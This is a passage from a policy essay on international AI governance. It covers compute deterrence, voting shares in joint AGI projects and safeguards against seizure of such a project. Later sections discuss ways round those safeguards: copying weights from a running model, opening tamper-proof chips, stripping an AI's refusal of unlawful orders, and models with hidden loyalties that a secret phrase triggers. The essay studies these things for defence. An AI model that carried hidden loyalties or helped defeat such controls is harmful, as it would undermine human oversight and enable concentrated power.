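*C* would probably rise a lot. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, because AI and robots do most of the work. Davidson adds that states would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. That would mean destroying most of the physical economy. The threat would therefore become less believable as the plan made the world richer.

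Kokotajlo accepts that someone might call the others' bluff. He imagines a new American president who trusts American companies' safety arguments and lets them build superintelligence, while other governments are worried but not enough to wreck their economies. He thinks even this would be better than the current race, because people would have had several more years to study the danger. That is persuasive if alignment research has gone well by then, but much less so if the deal collapses in 2033 over a war in Taiwan, with alignment unsolved and 100 times as much compute available.

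One of Davidson's suggestions is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but the plan would then depend on an AI enforcer, and a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone could correct the mistake.

Davidson's main alternative is to stop building data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal failed, the race would be less sudden, because new chips take time to make. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable plan but prefers his own, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text. Both men want to keep progress reversible. Kokotajlo says states can destroy chips, but Davidson doubts that they would.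 Davidson isn't sure which plan is safer, but would start with software progress because governments could easily add compute later and would be very reluctant to give it up.

### No procedure for settling disputes

Governments would need some way to resolve a disagreement before anyone considered destroying a data center. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has none. It quotes a passage in which a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let AI systems keep learning after release and might make pre-release safety tests unreliable. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators see no need for one. The two presidents yell at each other, bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. In the scenario, states generally ban whatever a majority of nations thinks unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

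The essay argues that an agreement should narrow what its members can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. It also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A state could also use the threat for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of both countries' compute.

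Kokotajlo answers that his team debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better design. He thinks research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to work out the rest as they went. He may be right, since governments would at least be arguing about the same evidence. But they would have to expose their economies to their greatest rival before getting any of these benefits, and few would do so without knowing what the rival could demand.

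Any voting rule would be hard to agree on. If votes followed the scenario's shares of compute in 2040, the United States would have 35%, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Any two of the three could outvote the third, so neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone. Giving each of them a veto would fix this, but the two would again settle their disputes by threats.

### Who could read the data

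Equipment that detects secret training might also reveal what people ask their AI systems. Kokotajlo says data centers serving customers would remain private. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the physical connections would make it easy for governments to read almost everything, and that the plan's privacy guarantees are weak. By its account, data centers' promise not to keep customers' data could cover the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. A weaker, probabilistic promise could cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion could run with no promise. At those limits, the full guarantee would apply to about one millionth of the compute. The plan would also ban further advanced open models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running one on their own computers.

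Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A would give governments the tools for repression while doing little to prevent abuse. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already look inside data centers and block the release of models, and that monitoring would let the public and other countries see what that government can see. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks this understates the change, because the government now has to give a company a reason, even a false one, for wanting its records, and direct access to the hardware would remove that step. In the discussion of the response, its authors concede that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now.

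Kokotajlo asks his critics whether there would be any less surveillance under the alternatives, which would leave fewer companies and countries in control of AI. He adds that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private computing and without the ban on open models, though he expects that open models would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan on the ground that China and the United States need to know where all the chips are, so that neither has to trust the other. But a chip's location reveals much less than the data passing through it. States could track every chip and still strictly limit who may read customers' data. The threat of destruction would not enforce that limit, however, because China would be very unlikely to sacrifice its own data centers to stop Washington from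 reading Americans' messages.

### Does the consortium remove the center?

The consortium would have far less power than a world AI agency. It would not train models or command forces, so anyone who took control of it could not use a superior AI against its members. Companies in many countries would have similar systems, and outsiders could examine how they were built.

Plan A removes the central enforcer, but the consortium would still decide which research everyone had to stop. Those decisions would depend mostly on the United States and China, the two governments best able to threaten the rest. Their presidents could settle the hardest questions between themselves. Plan A has no written rules for how the consortium makes decisions and no written limit on what the two presidents could demand of smaller states.

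States could write many of those rules without creating a world government. They could list banned methods in advance, suspend any disputed research for a fixed period, and let an independent technical panel publish its judgment before leaders start to bargain. They could also agree on smaller penalties, such as letting a rival withhold the messages that keep a tenth of the violator's chips running.

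A threat to impose a small penalty is more believable than a threat to destroy most of the economy, but a small penalty is also easier to misuse. A government that would never wreck its own economy over a tariff might switch off some of its rival's chips for a week. The treaty would have to specify who could impose such a penalty, for which violations and for how long, and let the accused state challenge it.

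## Membership, votes and ownership in a joint multinational AI project

In a joint multinational AI project, several governments would fund and oversee the training of advanced AI, instead of leaving it to separate companies, as Plan A does. Most of the restraint on the project would have to come from its members. How far they could restrain it would depend on who they were, what they owned and how they voted.

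### Five models

The most familiar proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments paid for them together. Governments could share the cost of large computing clusters in the same way. But CERN is easier for rivals to share because its research has little military use, whereas advanced AI has a great deal. A member of an AI project could also steal the model.

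Belfield therefore prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. One precedent is the F-35 fighter program, which has three tiers of partner countries. Countries that pay more get more of the technology, better chances to bid for contracts and earlier access to the aircraft. The program is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more exclusive body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A fourth model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The fifth is Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, in which one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. This would require no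 new international organization.

| Model | Who joins | Who owns it | Who votes | Limits on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN-like laboratory | Governments, possibly including rivals | Member states | Member states, with one vote each at CERN | None |
| MAGIC | States that sign the agreement | Member states | Member states | No other advanced AI development |
| Intelsat in 1964 | The United States and its allies, then others | Members that invest | Members, in proportion to their use of the system | No separate regional systems |
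| US-led allied partnership | The United States, allied democracies and companies | Governments and companies | Partners under American leadership | No advanced chips for countries without approved AI rules |
| Open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Shareholders | Shareholders, perhaps with unequal votes | None, unless governments favor a single company |

A few shareholders could control the company even if many people owned shares. In Bostrom's example, three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 99.9% of shares were in the lowest class and 0.1% in the highest, the owners of that 0.1% would have just over half the votes. The company would also have to obey its host government, which could seize it. Bostrom hopes that powerful shareholders around the world would defend their property rights, and he wants the host government to promise not to nationalize the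 company.

### How Intelsat shared its votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat deserves as much attention as CERN, because satellites, like AGI, had commercial and strategic value. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but chose a joint project mainly to gain influence in developing countries and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a system that would mostly serve rich countries. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and the founding members signed interim agreements two years later.

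Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted some long domestic calls, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could gain at most 17% combined, and the agreements guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

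However, fourteen kinds of important decision required the United States' votes plus another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days.

These numbers mattered because Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them. With their support, the United States could pass a budget over the objections of every European member, but only after a two-month delay. For the other important decisions, it needed at least four more percentage points from Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

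The interim agreements also committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system in the early 1960s but did not have the technology. They expected to catch up, so they accepted a weak position for a few years in return for a later renegotiation. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it, and created a procedure for approving separate regional systems.

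The promise of new terms was valuable because the American lead was shrinking. The leading member of an AGI project might instead grow stronger every month. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then have less reason to trade later influence for early control. The other members would also have less to bargain with when the terms were renegotiated.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

William MacAskill adapts Intelsat's design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He tentatively prefers such a project to an American government project, regulated private companies or a project under the United Nations. He worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and expects many of the details to be wrong, though they are specific enough for others to check.

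The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they have essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries could join later, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

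Countries that stayed outside the project, respected this limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude all other non-members from trade related to AI.

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
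| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include which company develops the AI, what values it must follow, when to release a model or its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

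### What the United States could decide alone

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make any ordinary decision by itself. It could also block any major one, because all the other members together would have at most 48%. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks the United States would not join otherwise, and because the likely alternative is AGI controlled by the United States alone.

Six of the nine founders have to agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore need five of the other eight, and any four of those eight could block a decision. Even with its four Five Eyes partners, the United States would have to persuade at least one of the chip-producing countries.

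If all equity carried votes, the two-thirds vote would be even harder to win. Suppose the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, at about 1.9% each. The United States and five of them would have 61.4% and need about 5.3 more points from other members. All nine founders together would have 67%, just above the threshold.

MacAskill's list of major decisions leaves some important powers to the United States. It omits the budget, which Intelsat counted as an important decision, and the choice of whether to begin or pause a training run. Two thirds of the votes would have to approve the general safety policy, but a majority could push ahead quickly wherever that policy left room for judgment.

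The United States could veto enforcement of the project's agreements, so the other members could not legally punish it for breaking them. MacAskill also proposes putting kill switches in the data centers and dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders, which would give them a check that does not depend on votes.

### A gap in the treaty text

MacAskill's main proposal requires two thirds of the founders to agree. The draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the vote share. It also bars companies from voting but doesn't specify whether their equity still counts toward the total.

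If equity held by companies does not count toward the vote, and companies buy the whole 23%, only 77 percentage points of equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of them, or about 67.5%, which is more than two thirds. Under the treaty as written, it could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

If *c* percent of the equity carries no votes, the American share of the votes is 52 / (100 − *c*). It reaches two thirds when *c* is 22.

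| Equity without votes | Votes in total | American share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% |
| Half of the later buyers' 23% | 88.5 | 58.8% |
| All but one point of the 23% | 78 | 66.7% |
| The whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% |
| The 23% and the 10% for countries in good standing | 67 | 77.6% |

Companies might never buy that much, but the problem could arise anyway. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so nobody would own any of it at the start. If unsold equity carried no votes, the United States would begin with 67.5% of the vote while members were choosing a developer and deciding what values to give the AI.

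The 10% of the equity for countries in good standing could widen the gap. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the governing board, so most of those countries would have no representative there. If their equity did not vote either, companies would need to buy only 12% of the equity, about half of what was on sale, to bring the American share to two thirds.

The omission is probably an oversight and would be easy to correct. If the treaty included the founders' rule, the United States would again need five partners, whatever its share of the votes. The treaty could instead count all equity toward the total. Even if companies owned the whole 23%, the United States would then need 14.7 of the other 25 points that carried votes. A third option is Intelsat's formula, which set the required majority at the American vote plus a fixed percentage, so the United States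 could never act alone on an important matter. The advantage of the founders' rule over the other two is that no one can gain influence by buying equity.

### Who is left out

The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's people but would own 67% of the project. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI.

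Half of the 10% of equity for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and the other half according to population. If every country qualified, China and India would each receive roughly 1% of the equity, and a very small country about 0.03%. These shares could be worth a great deal if AGI made the world much richer, but they would bring almost no influence.

China could join as a later member. MacAskill does not make it a founder because he assumes the United States would refuse, and he leaves out Taiwan partly to make Chinese participation more likely. Even if China bought the entire 23%, it could not block a major decision alone, because blocking one takes more than a third of the votes. It would also have no vote in the founders' count. In return for membership, it would have to stop training its most advanced models without the project's approval.

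A Chinese government would be unlikely to accept such terms while it could still compete. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat and in 1971 started its own network, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Forethought explains that Soviet satellite technology was behind and that most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so a rival system offered little benefit. China has much stronger reasons to compete in AI and trails the United States by much less. Intersputnik's failure to grow is therefore weak evidence that excluding China would be safe.

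The project could also provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, since China might see little difference between an American bid for dominance and a bid by nine countries with the United States holding most of the votes. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage makes a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and would seek agreements with adversaries only after the allied project had absorbed the remaining Western ones. By then, the project might be far enough ahead to dictate the terms, and if China foresaw this, it would have reason to act earlier.

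Open global investment would let rivals buy stakes from the beginning, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom concedes that this would not persuade them to give up their own AI programs today. He thinks it might make those programs less urgent, and that states might rely on the shared project if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race would probably end in catastrophe.

Bostrom's model would also spread ownership more widely than a national project, though still very unevenly. He measures the inequality of each with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. An American government project would score about 0.96 worldwide even if every American had an equal stake, because everyone else would have nothing. Global stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The poorest half of humanity would have little say under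 either arrangement.

### Starting with a few countries

Intelsat is the best evidence for a small founding group. The American government decided within a month of the 1962 law not to negotiate through the United Nations. It feared the Soviet Union would cause delays and developing countries would demand one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, which also saved time. The network covered every continent by 1969, only five years after the interim agreements.

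Speed could matter even more for AGI, because a treaty signed after one country had built it would come too late to share control. A small group would also have fewer people who could leak the model, and the Five Eyes countries already exchange secret intelligence. The four founders outside the Five Eyes have something the United States needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing the most advanced chips.

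The strongest argument against a narrow start is that the founders would make the most important decisions, including what values the AI has and who can join later, while other countries waited for a new treaty. MacAskill's draft calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's development, or by 2045 if that is sooner. If takeoff lasted only 18 months, as in Gan's model with three racing labs, the new negotiation might begin when the project no longer needed anything from the excluded countries.

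The founders might also be poor at restraining each other. Most of them rely on the United States for military protection, so four of them might not be willing to vote against it on a question it considered vital. A larger group would include more countries willing to say no, but also more that might block a sensible decision or pass on secrets.

Starting with a few members seems reasonable for building the organization but not for settling the AI's long-term goals. The treaty could schedule the new negotiation earlier, such as when AI can do most AI research, and require broader approval for any decision that later members could not reverse. The US government would probably resist both changes. If it refused them, that would suggest to the other founders that their votes might have little influence.

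### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government has adopted a plan like MacAskill's, and the Trump administration has rejected much weaker ones. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He was due to meet Xi Jinping in New York days later (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

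Other governments want common rules. In September, the leaders of more than 20 countries supported the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the call asks for mandatory testing before release and suggests a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance but not develop AI. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign.

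Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to work on shared methods of testing, incident reports and early warnings, but not to build AI together. Four of MacAskill's founding countries signed it, namely Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States and China did not sign.

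France wants joint development as well. On the day of Trump's speech, President Emmanuel Macron proposed that countries pool money and compute to build advanced open-source AI, so that nobody had to be a vassal of a great power (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). Ten weeks later, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes as an open, nonprofit research laboratory. It is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

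The new laboratory is closest to the CERN model. It aims to keep researchers in Europe and reduce dependence on foreign technology, and it would not stop anyone else from developing AI. It is also small. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of processors.

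If the processors matched Nvidia's H100 and ran at about 40% of their top speed, a year's allowance would provide roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with all of them would use about a seventh of the compute that would require permission under MacAskill's treaty. Newer chips would narrow the gap, but the laboratory would need far more compute to compete with the American or Chinese leaders in AI.

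The new laboratory could still help its members bargain. MacAskill suggests that democracies outside the United States form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They could offer money, researchers and chip-making equipment, or threaten to withhold them. Germany and the Netherlands belong to the laboratory and are also on his list of founders. An American government that dislikes international projects might prefer one in which it had 52% of the votes to a foreign coalition it did not control. The Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting either.

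## Safeguards against seizure of a joint AI project

Votes restrain a joint project only if the people who control its computers respect the result. Under MacAskill's plan, six of the nine founding countries would have to approve a major decision. But if the United States lost such a vote, it could send soldiers into the data centers on its territory. The project's managers could also use its AI to gain power for themselves, or a small group of staff could do so without the managers' knowledge.

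With some safeguards, anyone who seized the project would still need something physical that others hold, such as a key or a supply of working chips. Other safeguards are promises, which work only as long as people keep them or can be punished for breaking them. A project with overwhelming power could break its promises because no one could punish it.

### Data centers and shutdown switches

The plan, published by Forethought, would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers. MacAskill wants the switches mainly in case the United States takes full control of the data centers after the project creates AGI.

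The other founders could then shut down the half on their own territory, but the American half might still be enough to dominate them. The switches would therefore have to work inside the United States, where American troops could cut the connection. Cutting it would disable a switch that has to send a stop signal, but chips that need regular permission to keep running, like those in Plan A, would shut down once the permissions stopped arriving.

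Remote shutdown can conflict with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone and recommends disconnecting its data centers from outside networks, which rules out remote shutdown. Under its proposal, the president would order a halt through a designated person inside the project. In a joint project, foreign governments could hardly rely on that person to act against the United States, but they could station their own officers in each data center to load new chip licenses by hand. A host that expelled the officers could keep using the chips until the licenses expired, which would take up to a month with monthly licenses or a week with weekly ones.

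The founders could misuse the switches too. Suppose each of the nine has an independent 2% chance per year of trying to stop the project for a bad reason. If any one of them could do so alone, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 17% a year. If two had to agree, it would be about 1.3%. But requiring two would make it easier for a host state to prevent a justified shutdown, since it would need to pressure only eight founders instead of all nine.

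### Splitting the key

MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights so that at least two thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them. The standard method is threshold secret sharing, which would give each founder a share of the encryption key.

In a simpler case, the key is 7, the height at which the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis. One member receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

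For a six-of-nine rule, the project would use a curve with more terms:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

Here *k* is the key, and the project chooses the other five coefficients at random. The first founder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key. With the arithmetic used for this purpose, five points leave every possible key equally likely. Any four founders can block access by refusing to supply their shares, since only five would remain.

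The choice of threshold involves a trade-off. In the next table, each founder has an independent 10% chance of failing to supply its share when the project legitimately needs it, and an independent 10% chance of having its share stolen.

| Shares needed | Founders needed to block | Chance that enough founders supply their shares | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | More than 99.9% | 5.3% |
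| 6 | 4 | 99.2% | 0.006% |
| 9 | 1 | 39% | One in a billion |

Six looks like a good compromise on these numbers. But if all nine founders stored their shares in the same type of device, a single flaw could expose every share.

Equal shares would also let six of the other eight founders unlock the weights without the United States. The United States would probably object, since MacAskill's voting rules would give it a veto over major decisions. The project could instead require two keys, one held by the United States and one that any five of the other eight founders could rebuild. Unlocking the weights would then require the United States and five partners, as a major decision would under the voting rules.

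The basic technology works. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), blockchain systems widely use a related method to approve transactions without putting the whole key in one place. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a statistical analysis in which only three sites working together could decrypt the results. The results matched those of an ordinary calculation almost exactly.

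Even a superintelligence could not work out the key from five shares, because they do not contain enough information. But it might still break the encryption without the key. Anthropic and OpenAI have already found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, so the project would need to choose its encryption methods carefully and be ready to replace them.

### A running model is harder to share

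Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. A computer running the model needs the weights in usable form, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them.

Cryptographers can run a model while its weights stay divided among several parties, but this is extremely slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that LLaMA-7B, a small model by today's standards, takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) this way. A 400-token answer would take about 33 hours.

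Secure enclaves, which are sealed environments inside a processor, slow a model down by less than 7%. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the British government's AI safety institute and Anthropic shared control of a test inside an enclave. The setup was meant to hide the institute's questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's model from the institute. The test took less than two hours, but it used GPT-2, a tiny model that was already public, so it did not show that two parties can share control of a leading model this way.

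More ambitious designs would build the protection into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt the weights before sending them out, so that only certain other chips can read them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that would permanently disable the chip if someone tried to open it.

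The founders would also have to trust whoever made the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs each supply a security processor, and that the chip lock itself if the two processors disagree. Aarne and Petrie also propose examining perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But they note that a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of catching it.

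A host state would possess the chips and could spend years learning to open them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that no hardware is completely tamper-proof, so the realistic aim is to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do. That evidence would be much less useful if the host had already copied a superintelligence, because the other founders might no longer be able to respond.

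These chips are also not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that the most ambitious controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A joint project could move faster because it would need to equip only its own data centers, but its founders would still have to start well before they expected AGI.

Another option is to split the running model between data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes having one internationally monitored data center do a small but crucial part of the calculation, such as a single layer of the model. If that data center were in Japan, the United States could seize every American site and still have an incomplete model. However, a country with all the other layers might be able to retrain the missing one.

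Belfield expects participating states to want the model's weights, and points out that running the model in several countries can make it faster and more efficient. Giving members complete copies would also keep the host from being the only country with the AI. But each copy would give a thief another target, and any member could use its own copy without the others' permission.

None of this stops managers who are already allowed to use the model from misusing it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes this point about "model locking", which requires several parties to approve a model's release and can keep the model from leaving the project.

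### Builders, testers and those who authorize use

A manager could misuse the AI more easily if the same people built it, tested it and decided who could use it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating several of these roles. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each new stage, but would not decide whether to go ahead, so that pressure to continue would be less likely to distort its estimates. A civilian board of technical experts would make that decision by supermajority, for example before staff began using a new model or gave it access to more systems.

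Any member of the technical staff could immediately stop a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The person who carried out the order to stop would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. To guard against a coup, the project could also let staff stop suspicious uses of a finished model, since plotters might not need to train a new one.

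Staff also need a safe way to report concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a panel of people outside the employee's chain of command, a representative to speak for employees who want to stay anonymous, and a right of appeal. American law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger may be hard to prove for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect anyone who discloses information in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. A joint project would also need to let employees report to any founding government, because the host state's secrecy laws might otherwise silence them.

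Urgent warnings could go to all nine governments at once, so no manager could hold them back. The United States built a similar system for its own intelligence agencies in 1959. Within a year, the system had cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These measures would make a secret plot by managers or staff much harder, because more people would have to join it or fail to notice it. They would do less against the host state, which could arrest the auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse largely leaves the concentration of power out of her paper, but she does ask the project to plan for an internal coup, and says the response may require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. In a joint project, the nearest army would usually belong to the host, so this plan would fail if the host was behind the coup.

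### Rules for the AI itself

Plotters would also need the AI's help. To keep them from getting it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend in *AI-enabled coups* that developers publish rules for how their models behave, including a rule against helping with a coup, and let auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend giving more than one group access to the most powerful capabilities. MacAskill's draft treaty would forbid the project from making its AI loyal to any single country or person.

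Publishing the rules its models must follow would let the project's staff and foreign governments notice when a model broke them. Hidden loyalties are harder to detect, because a model could behave well until it received a secret phrase that no tester had thought to try. Auditors would be more likely to find them if they could also examine the training data and every later change to the model. The project could assign these audits to teams from several founding countries and keep a permanent record of who asked the AI to do what.

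Whoever controlled the training could still remove an AI's refusal to obey unlawful orders. The founders could try to prevent this with chips that carry out a training run only if enough founders have signed it. Ansari lists this multi-party approval as a possible hardware control but considers enforcement built into hardware one of the least mature kinds.

### Expiry dates and the right to leave

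A treaty can limit how long the project keeps its powers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that an agreement to limit AI training end after five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

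Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly an outsider might catch up, since developers have built a leading data center in about that time. By comparison, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, and the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months. A right to leave can also cause disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members do not recognize the withdrawal.

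A treaty creating a joint AI project would need to specify whether the weights will be deleted, divided or transferred to a new body when the project expires. Otherwise, the host state and the company that built the AI would be in the best position to keep them. An agreement that only limits training would not need such a term, because when it expires, each country regains its freedom to act.

The project could also ignore its expiry date. The founders could make that harder by having the chip licenses expire on the same day unless six founders signed new ones. But shutting the AI down automatically would be dangerous if people relied on it by then for protection against misaligned systems. A short extension with the project's powers reduced, for example by a ban on training anything more capable, would give the founders time to replace it.

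Leaving would give members leverage only if they took something with them. If the eight smaller founders hosted equal parts of their half of the compute, four that left would remove 25% of the total. The remaining five key shares would also be too few to unlock the stored weights. However, if one of the four supplied its share during the notice period, the five remaining founders could unlock the weights and create a new key, so the treaty would have to specify whether that was allowed. If the host gave notice, the others would need to suspend its access immediately, because the four-month notice period would give it plenty of time to copy the model.

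Finke also warns that a global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member. A member might then be free to leave but unable to protect itself from the project.

### Courts and citizens

The founders could let an international court decide whether someone had broken the treaty, but a court cannot make a great power obey. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining that country's harbors. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

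A ruling could still help the founders act together. Four governments might each suspect the host of cheating but be afraid to withhold their key shares alone. If they had all promised in advance to withhold their shares whenever the court found a serious violation, a ruling would give each government more reason to expect the others to act.

Courts could only apply the joint project's rules, which a few governments would write. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by cooperating but settle for a hare if they stop trusting each other. On this view, companies and countries could slow down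 without a world power forcing them to, if each could see that the others were slowing down too. That requires verification and a witness that everyone believes. Evaluators hired by the companies cannot fully fill this role, especially if the companies also set the standards.

Landemore and Tang focus on the pace of AI in general, but an assembly could also watch over a joint project. If an assembly of 1,000 reflected the world's population, more than 900 members would come from outside the nine founding countries. These members would have less reason to excuse a founder's misconduct, although their own governments might pressure them.

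A citizens' assembly would be too slow to respond to a coup in progress. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that assemblies are better at setting limits before an emergency and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. For example, an assembly could decide which uses of AI the project may never allow, and later judge whether an emergency shutdown was justified.

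The assembly's decisions would have little legal force. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, expects a global AI constitution written by citizens to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by violating. She also describes using AI to gather the views of hundreds of millions of people quickly, and warns that the models' values are often more extreme than those of the people whose views they would summarize. A joint project should not use its own AI for this, because a faction that controlled the AI could influence how the public judges its conduct.

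### Which safeguards a powerful project could ignore

| Safeguard | What someone who seized the project would still need | How they might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in several countries | The compute abroad | Build more at home |
| Expiring chip licenses | New licenses from other founders | Open the chips or make new ones |
| Split key | Shares from other founders | Copy the weights while the model is running, or break the encryption |
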